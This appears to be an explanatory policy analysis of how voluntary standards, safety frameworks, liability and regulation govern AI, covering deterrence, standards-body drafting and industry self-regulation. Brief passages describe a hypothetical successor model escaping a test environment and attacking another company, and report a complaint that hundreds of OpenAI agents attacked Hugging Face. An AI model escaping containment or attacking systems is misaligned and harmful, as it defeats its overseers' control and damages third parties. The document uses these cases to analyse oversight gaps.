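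Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Fryc says that most American courts consider industry standards when they decide whether a product was defective, though a minority do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner*, for example, Pennsylvania courts kept a jury from hearing that a scaffold met industry standards. It is not yet settled whether harm from AI counts as harm from a defective product, although several lawsuits over chatbots rely on that theory.

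Standards can also affect punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Compliance is usually evidence of good faith, but Fryc lists cases in which it did not protect the company. In one, *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, the manufacturer met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned customers. The case is relevant to frontier developers because their own tests often reveal dangers that no standard mentions.

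Fryc's conclusion that frameworks such as NIST's are effectively becoming legal requirements goes too far for now. The playground standards contained specific advice about equipment and surfaces, while NIST's framework leaves most choices to the organisation. Evidence that a hospital "followed NIST" does little to show whether it tested enough letters. Courts have also decided few AI cases on this point, and a case comes to court only after someone has been hurt, worked out that AI was involved and found the money to sue. Lawyers may well advise companies to follow the framework anyway, because doing so costs less than a trial.

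### When a public promise becomes deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's statement about safety as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies even if the company had no duty to make the statement.

Privacy policies show how much legal force a voluntary text can gain. The FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. Facebook settled in 2012 and agreed to an order that turned its voluntary promises into specific legal obligations. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order.

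Safety frameworks are harder to enforce this way. An investigator can check a factual claim such as "We test every model before release", but "We aim to develop AI responsibly" probably isn't specific enough to be false. A promise about the future is not deceptive merely because the company later changes its mind, and the Seoul commitments and most safety frameworks openly allow changes. A developer that announces a weaker policy before acting on it faces much less legal risk than one that leaves the old promise on its website. Consumers also can't sue under the federal law themselves, so enforcement depends heavily on whether the FTC is interested. State laws partly fill that gap, as California's case against OpenAI shows.

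*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match their statements to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible advice for clients, but it could lead companies to promise less, leaving the public with fewer false assurances but also fewer specific ones to rely on.

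### Standards in purchasing contracts

A customer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract, which needs no new law and can happen quickly. If a bank requires its software supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the supplier loses it, the bank may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. The customer can also ask for things the standard leaves out, such as a maximum error rate, access to test results or notice before the supplier changes the model.

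Governments buy so much that their contract terms can influence a whole market. The European Commission supports model contract clauses that public bodies can use when they buy AI systems. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in contracts for large language models. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for taking the model out of service. The order shows that purchasing terms follow the buyer's priorities, which may have little to do with safety.

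Contracts usually bind only the parties who sign them. A patient or job applicant normally can't enforce a promise that a developer made to a hospital or employer. The hospital or employer may also decide not to enforce it, perhaps because changing suppliers would be expensive. A national government can bargain with a frontier developer, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, which are likely to limit what the clinic can claim.

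### Federal attempts to override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

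An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, and there is little federal AI law for it to conflict with. Congress could override state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes Congress less likely to pass a law that only removes state rules, though WilmerHale expects much more state and federal legislative activity.

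A national law could also copy what the states have done, as CSIS recommends. Its effect on state law would depend on its wording. If it overrode only state laws about frontier models, it could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave negligence and deception law in place. Courts could still use voluntary standards as evidence, and California could still accuse developers of misleading the public, but it might no longer be able to fine them for ignoring their own safety frameworks.

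## Coverage and enforcement compared

How well these texts protect people depends on where a model runs and who uses it. Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained a frontier model that handles text and images. A device maker and a bank build products on the model, the public can use it as a chatbot, and a more capable successor is running on the developer's own computers.

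### One model in five situations

The device maker adapts the model to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. It needs FDA clearance, which no generative AI device had received by September 2026, so this case is still partly hypothetical. Companies already build devices on foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, though its foundation model may not be a general-purpose one. There is little public information about what is inside such devices. By May 2026, only two of the FDA's 510(k) summaries used the term "foundation model", according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*.

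The FDA reviews the finished device and may know little about the model it uses. MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* explains that even the device maker may not know how another company's model works. The FDA has suggested "master files", in which developers could give it information about their models, but these would be voluntary. The device maker also needs the developer to keep supplying the version the device maker tested, since a new model could require a new review. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that hundreds of patients, health providers and companies have sent the FDA their views on regulating devices that use generative AI.

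The bank uses the model to assess loan applications, and must still give rejected applicants specific reasons. The federal guidance on model risk doesn't apply, because it excludes generative AI. Unlike a scorecard, a language model can write a fluent, specific reason for a refusal that has little to do with how it reached the decision.

Members of the public ask the chatbot about their symptoms. If the developer advertises it as a way to diagnose illness, the FDA could treat it as a medical device, because the exemption for advisory software covers advice to professionals, not patients. Its status is much less certain if the developer sells it as a general assistant and warns users not to rely on it for medical decisions. An injured user could sue, but someone who stayed at home with chest pain on the chatbot's advice may die, and their family may never see the conversation.

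One customer uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The break-in is a crime, and the developer's safety framework covers this kind of misuse. Meanwhile, the successor model escapes from a test environment and attacks another company. Because the successor has no customers yet, no regulator of medicine, lending or transport has authority over it.

| Situation | Voluntary text | Binding rule | Who might notice a failure | What could follow |
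|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an X-ray device | Device standards, such as ISO 14971 | Device law, for the device maker | FDA reviewers before sale, radiologists afterwards | Refusal of clearance, a recall or a court order to stop sales |
| Refusing a loan | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for the lender | The applicant, if the letter gives no reason; otherwise perhaps an inspector | Damages and penalties |
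| Giving health advice as a chatbot | NIST's framework | Device law if the developer sells it for diagnosis; otherwise mainly deception and injury law | The user or a doctor, and often nobody | A lawsuit, or action by the FTC or a state |
| Misused for a cyberattack | The developer's safety framework | Computer crime law, for the attacker; SB 53, for the developer | The victim, or the developer's account monitoring | Prosecution of the attacker; a fine if the developer broke its framework |
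| Running inside the developer's company | The developer's safety framework, the White House accord | SB 53, if the framework covers unreleased models; general law, such as public nuisance | The developer's staff and monitors, or the victim | A pause if the developer chooses one; a fine or court order |

Binding rules are strongest in the first two situations, where a regulator has authority over a specific product or decision. In the last two, the law mostly punishes the attacker, enforces the developer's own promises or compensates the victim. The chatbot falls between the two groups, although it probably has far more users than the device or the bank's system.

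### What each kind of rule misses

Domain-specific rules can address the harm a faulty model causes in one product without getting the model fixed. Suppose a bank and a medical device maker use the same model, and it sometimes overlooks the word "no", so that it reads "no missed payments" as "missed payments" and "no chest pain" as "chest pain". Applicants could sue the bank, and the FDA could press the device maker to recall its product if the fault affected it. Neither step would require the developer to fix the model, and other customers might keep using it for months. Waymo could repair its cars quickly because it owned the fleet. Here, the bank and the device maker answer to regulators but don't control the model, and the developer, which does control it, may not hear about the problem.

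Safety frameworks apply to the model itself, but their thresholds are too high for most everyday harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people a week ask the chatbot about their health, and its advice seriously injures one in every 100,000. That would be 100 people a week, or 5,200 a year. Bad medical advice is not one of the capabilities OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 wouldn't treat the injuries as a catastrophe either, because it counts only deaths and injuries from a single incident.

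### What 684 federal documents cover

The same imbalance partly appears in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study of 684 US federal laws, bills, orders and other texts on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model classified each document by 24 risks and 14 sectors. A document gave "good coverage" if it described specific measures in some detail rather than only mentioning them in passing.

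| Risk or sector | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13% | 27% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 29% |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 26% |
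| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| *National security* | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| *Health care and social assistance* | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| *Finance and insurance* | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Hung and colleagues then compared these counts with a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). The median rating for finance was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. To measure the gap, the researchers converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Only 20% of the documents on fraud and scams mention finance, so a rating of 5 would give a gap of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance and health care have the largest gaps when the score also accounts for how detailed the documents are.

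The gaps don't prove that people are unprotected. The gap for fraud would be zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would expect. The collection also includes bills that never passed and leaves out general laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A low count for finance could mean that Congress has neglected it, or that older law already covers it. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that general rules may not fully address problems such as opaque decisions.

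The figures are more worrying for risks that no older law was written to address. Only nine documents mention the risks of several agents acting together, and only one discusses them in detail. According to California's complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face half a year after the collection ended.

### When a penalty deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money when the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue can make an extra $50 million by releasing its model a month early, which would mean skipping an outside test that it promised in its safety framework. Suppose also that the developer sees a 20% chance that it will be caught and fined. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and 3% of revenue in the EU.

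| | $1 million cap | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection | $200,000 | $120 million |
| Gain from the breach | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of detection needed to deter | None is high enough | More than 8.3% |

Under the cap, skipping the test is profitable even if the developer is certain to be caught. If a court counted 300 violations, however, the expected fine would be $60 million (300 × $1 million × 20%), just enough to deter. The EU's percentage-based fine deters much better on these assumptions, but only if the Commission is willing to impose large fines. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $12 million at the same odds, and skipping the test would again be profitable.

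The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. An employer in New York City could owe up to $547,500 for one year-long violation of the bias-audit law. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is about $5,500, which may well be less than the cost of an audit.

Some of the strongest penalties restrict sales rather than impose fines. If the developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a three-month withdrawal from that market would cost it $1.25 billion in sales. Even a 5% chance of withdrawal means an expected loss of $62.5 million in sales, although the loss of profit would be smaller. The device maker has a more immediate reason to obey, because it can't sell its product until the FDA has seen the test results. A missing test is therefore almost certain to be noticed. A recall can be a weaker deterrent if, as with Waymo, it takes only a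 software update.

The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the possibility that executives want to obey the law. A developer in a close race might value a month's lead at far more than $50 million. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a model helped cause a disaster, the damage could be more than any company could pay, and no fine would repair it. That is a reason to check the most dangerous models before release, even where fines deter most breaches.

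### The case for voluntary standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make one of the fullest arguments for relying on private standards. They compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, without claiming that standards are ideal, because requiring perfection would rule out every option.

Speed is a large part of the case for voluntary standards. European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft. Thresholds based on computing power can also become outdated. In early 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power. Some commentators said this would have made the thresholds in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, obsolete before they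 took effect. Standards bodies can start work without new legal powers, and their members often know about technical changes before regulators do.

Mueller and Yoo also argue that competition improves standards. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi, which was faster and had a longer range, won. A government that had required Bluetooth might have held everyone back. Standards can also cross borders more easily than laws, so a company can build one system instead of a different one for each country.

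These advantages are real but weaker for safety than for Wi-Fi. A laptop maker has a strong reason to adopt the Wi-Fi standard because a laptop without it is hard to sell, but a bank may lose nothing by ignoring a standard on discrimination. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards impose costs without an immediate benefit, and that AI systems don't need global uniformity as the internet does. But they argue that companies will adopt strict standards anyway to avoid regulation, and they advise governments to keep the threat of regulation credible. Their argument therefore depends on governments being able and willing to pass binding rules.

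The record on speed is also mixed, as the long delay to the AI Act's standards shows. Mueller and Yoo also warn against rushing. In the 1980s, ISO planned a complete set of network standards in advance with support from many governments, but its standards lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tested. Laws can be made more flexible, too. According to CSIS, the EU can apply its strictest duties to a smaller model if it decides that the model poses a systemic risk.

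### The case for existing domain-specific rules

Others would leave AI to existing laws. Most harm from AI happens when somebody uses it for a particular purpose, and regulators often have decades of experience with that purpose. The FDA knows how to test whether a device finds collapsed lungs, which is much easier than testing whether a model is "safe" in general. A rejected applicant has the same rights whether a person or a computer made the decision, so companies can't escape the law by changing their technology. Legislators also don't have to write a definition of AI that might soon be out of date. Mueller and Yoo make part of this argument, pointing out that discrimination law covers automated hiring, housing and loan decisions, and that careless developers can be liable for injuries.

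The argument is good for the X-ray device and the loan. It is less convincing for the chatbot, because people can ask it medical, legal and financial questions in one conversation, even if its developer sells it for none of these uses. It fails for the model inside the developer's company, because there is no patient, borrower or passenger to bring in a regulator. Injury law applies there, but usually only after someone has been hurt and worked out the cause. Mueller and Yoo themselves say existing law is adapting to AI slowly and incompletely.

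Better enforcement would solve some problems without a new AI law. New York City could look for missing bias audits, and bank regulators could extend their guidance to language models. Neither change would show whether an unreleased model could hack into a hospital's computer systems.

### The case for binding rules on frontier models

Only the developer can change the model, test it before anyone else has access, or stop training it. A rule that applies to the developer could therefore require it to fix a fault once for every customer, and could cover dangers that arise before there are any customers. It would also help with the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because a law can require a careful company's rivals to pause too.

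In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu presents voluntary rules as useful first steps that should lead to binding law. She says they are quick to draft and let companies help write the rules they will live under. But she warns that treating them as permanent would lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". One of her examples is the voluntary review scheme in Executive Order 14409.

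There is already some agreement on what such a law would contain. CSIS compared nine state bills, voluntary schemes and other frameworks and found four common requirements: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and taking measures to reduce them. All the US bills in the comparison cover cyberattacks, and most cover loss of control over AI.

The main objection to enforceable rules is that nobody knows how to set many of the necessary limits. A law that required a particular test could force companies to keep using it after researchers had found a better one, while a law that only required "adequate" safeguards would leave the developer to decide what was adequate. The government may also struggle to hire people who can judge whether safeguards are adequate. Mueller and Yoo point out that salaries for new AI PhDs have reached $800,000.

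That is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but not against every binding rule. Incident reports, access for inspectors and an independent power to stop a dangerous test don't require a settled measure of risk. They would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI did. But they would do little for the rejected loan applicant, so they can't replace domain-specific law.

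### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers can't yet say how voluntary AI schemes will work over decades, but they have studied a similar programme in the American chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so one firm's accident could damage the reputation of all of them.

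Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. Much like ISO/IEC 42001, it specified what companies had to organise but not what result they had to achieve. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short.

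King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Because large plants usually emit more, they compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted 120 units when similar plants emitted 100 would count as unusually dirty.

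The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their part of the industry. They did not clean up faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a method that can only detect the effect of joining or leaving during the study. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the program made things worse, but they found no sign that it helped. They suspect that some companies joined to improve their reputation and then did little to reduce their pollution.

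The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members' totals could easily have concluded that the programme was a success.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a more harmful effect. They used data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Average pollution in their sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was roughly equal to four years of progress.

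Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution, perhaps because an explosion destroys the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms other people. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. AI developers may likewise work harder to prevent the theft of their models than to keep the models from giving strangers bad advice.

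In 2005 the programme began to require certification by an independent body. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification might still have reduced pollution, which the comparison did not cover. But the result is a reason for caution about the White House accord, which leaves the scope of its audits undefined.

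The nuclear power industry had more success with a similar approach, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its association inspected power stations and could pass its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

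AI developers face some of the same pressure as chemical companies, but there is no public record of the harms their models cause that is comparable to chemical companies' emissions reports. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required companies to report their emissions whether or not they joined. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Whether voluntary schemes delay the law

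Companies may regulate themselves partly to make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain that this can work because the public must spend time and money to campaign for a law. Companies can prevent a campaign by improving just enough that the law is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth $30 million, and winning it would cost campaigners $10 million. The net gain would be $20 million, so they would campaign. If companies voluntarily provide $22 million of the same benefits, the law would add only $8 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public ends up with $22 million instead of $20 million, and the companies may prefer this to a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse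 off. They also find that companies cut toxic emissions more when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups.

The result depends on whether the public can tell what the companies' measures are worth. If they seem to be worth $22 million but are worth only $5 million, campaigners still don't act, and the public is $15 million worse off than under the law. The pollution studies suggest that Responsible Care may have been closer to this case. Voluntary AI schemes carry the same risk, because outsiders can rarely check what a developer has done.

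Experiments suggest that modest promises can reduce demand for stricter rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly weak programmes made all three groups less likely to seek tougher regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments were about the environment, so the effect for AI could be larger or smaller. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

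Voluntary schemes have not prevented all AI legislation. California and New York turned the safety frameworks that companies already published into legal duties, and the EU wrote a code to accompany its law. But CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that resembled existing company practice became law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. In 2023 OpenAI supported licences for powerful models, but Executive Order 14409 now rules out using its voluntary scheme as a basis for them. Company practice seems to have made modest laws easier to pass and stricter ones easier to reject, although industry lobbying and the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws could have produced a similar pattern.

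## How developers take part in drafting

Developers write their own safety frameworks and also help write standards, codes and government guidance. It is fairly easy to find out that a company took part, but much harder to find out whether it changed the text.

### From a proposal to a published standard

Suppose a developer wants an international standard to resemble its own policy for testing hiring software for bias. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, so the developer joins the national committee in a country where it has an office and persuades that committee to propose the project. At ISO, two-thirds of the countries voting must support a proposal, and at least four or five must offer experts to work on it.

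If the proposal succeeds, the developer has several more chances to shape the text:

| Stage | What the developer can do | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Persuade a national body to suggest the project and its scope | The approved title and scope |
| First draft | Offer its own policy as a starting point, or supply the editor | Nothing |
| Working group | Send experts to argue over each clause | Nothing |
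| Comments | Propose replacement wording | The draft, during a public enquiry |
| Vote | Help a national committee decide how to vote | The result |
| Interpretation | Help write guides and train auditors | The published guides |

Developers probably have the best opportunity to influence a standard when the first draft is written. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years. Shrishak says that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so companies that already have a policy "can set the frame". If a developer submits a policy of testing for bias by sex and ethnicity, for example, other members have to argue for adding age.

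Committees try to work by consensus, which means that no important group keeps opposing a major point. Members don't all have to agree. In a working group, the convenor, who leads the discussion, judges when the group has reached consensus.

Countries later vote on an ISO draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 21 countries vote yes and nine vote no, the draft has 70% support but fails because 30% of the votes are against it. A developer could therefore stop a draft by persuading a little over a quarter of the voting countries to vote against it.

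CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight. They normally hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 they agreed to skip the formal vote on late AI standards that had won enough support at the enquiry, and to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts. This saved time but gave people fewer chances to object.

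### How one company can speak for several countries

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Each country sends a delegation to JTC 21's main meetings, and a national committee decides what the delegation will say. In the smaller working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers.

A multinational company can join the national committee in every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting at which people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a similar pattern on a smaller scale. A company can also hire a consultant in a country where it has no office, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

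Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share of national AI committee members at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Membership lists may understate the influence of companies that can afford to be active. An official on one national committee said about 20 people kept up with the work and at most five wrote the text.

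Microsoft employees regularly lead the German, British and Irish delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, even if their employer dislikes it. But they usually have time to prepare, and their national committee usually respects their views, so they may influence that position.

### The cost of taking part

National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. These costs are small for a large company, but the time required can be a serious problem for others. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation says attending the meetings and gathering her members' views is a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit organisation needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

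Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers have a right to take part, but they can't vote. They also receive EU funding. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that yearly grants averaged €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental interests and €366,000 for trade unions. It says that EU funding covers most of their costs.

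The grants cover standards of every kind, not just those on AI. To take an invented but plausible example, if a developer employed five experts at €120,000 a year each and they spent half their time on AI standards, that work would cost €300,000 a year. This is nearly as much as the unions' grant for all their standards work.

An organisation without a vote can still influence drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. According to the Commission, consumer representatives have experts in every working group.

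### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who the others are or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom others had described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. By January 2025 it had identified 143 people:

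| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google at least one. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Corporate Europe Observatory names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the count mostly shows the influence of industry in general, and only a small part of it concerns frontier developers.

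Corporate Europe Observatory admits that its list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every person's membership. It sees no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention their membership online. That seems too confident, because consultants can use LinkedIn to find clients and so may have more reason than civil servants to advertise their place on the committee.

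In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that most participants came from industry, and considered this partly unavoidable because the standards are highly technical. It also said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, Corporate Europe Observatory's sample left out 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would have 39% of the places if none of those 57 worked for them, and about 68% if all of them did. The sample alone can't establish a corporate majority, though the Commission's admission supports one.

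The Commission later gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission did not say how many experts had answered or who counted as independent. A self-employed consultant who works for a developer might be classed as corporate in one count and independent in the other.

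### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry with a letter of 26 September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho thought this was hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which require the Commission to monitor the bodies' work in detail.

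The Commission replied that it did monitor the work. Seven officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. They advised on the law but did not write the text or vote on it.

The Commission also defended the secrecy, arguing that the public's right to see the law did not extend to drafts and minutes because they had no legal effect. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude companies that make AI systems and the committee would lose their expertise. The need for that expertise is a good reason to let those companies take part, but a much weaker reason to keep their names secret.

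In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public should see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's powers to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. She encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open and made several suggestions.

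The Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct, since CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Her finding doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

### A push that mostly failed

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of influence because some record exists of what companies wanted and what happened. An anonymous expert who worked on both the international and European committees said that large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use the ISO standard for the AI Act's quality management duty. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard also edited JTC 21's project on the subject.

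Other experts objected that a standard for an organisation's processes did not suit a law that regulates products. They also disliked ISO's idea of risk, which covers risks to the organisation. Under that idea, a company might have weighed a job applicant's right to fair treatment against its own lost profits.

JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line, keep what fitted the Act and write the rest itself. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management duty, and a new standard, EN 18286, eventually gained legal effect instead. The companies did not get what they reportedly wanted, although some wording from the ISO standard may well have survived. The argument also delayed the project by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but offered no proof.

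Companies can still influence European standards through earlier work at ISO and IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found listed editors for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven editors worked for companies.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Commission gave the drafting of the AI Act's Code of Practice on general-purpose models to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics. They included Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of safety frameworks with ISO standards. The chairs and vice-chairs divided the work among four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

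Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code in July 2025. Participants could comment on each draft in writing and in meetings.

Model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. There, developers could explain their objections at length and answer questions without a critic present to challenge them. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that providers would do most of the drafting work, which seems exaggerated, since the chairs wrote the drafts and could reject companies' requests.

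At least one important provision changed during drafting. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of other risks to consider. The compulsory list now had four items: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The final Code kept those four, but signatories must also consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

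The change has a reasonable legal explanation. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate. But Google and Meta had publicly criticised the earlier drafts, and a shorter compulsory list meant less work for developers. Several members of the European Parliament protested that the change weakened the Act. The published drafts show that the text changed in developers' favour, but not whether a developer asked for the change or whether the chairs would have made it anyway.

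### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

NIST writes its own guidance and invites anyone to comment. For the AI Risk Management Framework, it published a concept paper and two drafts before the final version and received about 400 sets of formal comments. It published comments, so outsiders can compare what a company requested with the version that followed.

Suppose a developer asks NIST to replace "test before every release" with "test regularly", and the next draft contains the new wording. That change is much better evidence of the developer's influence than a list of workshop attendees, but it isn't proof, because other organisations might have asked for the same thing.

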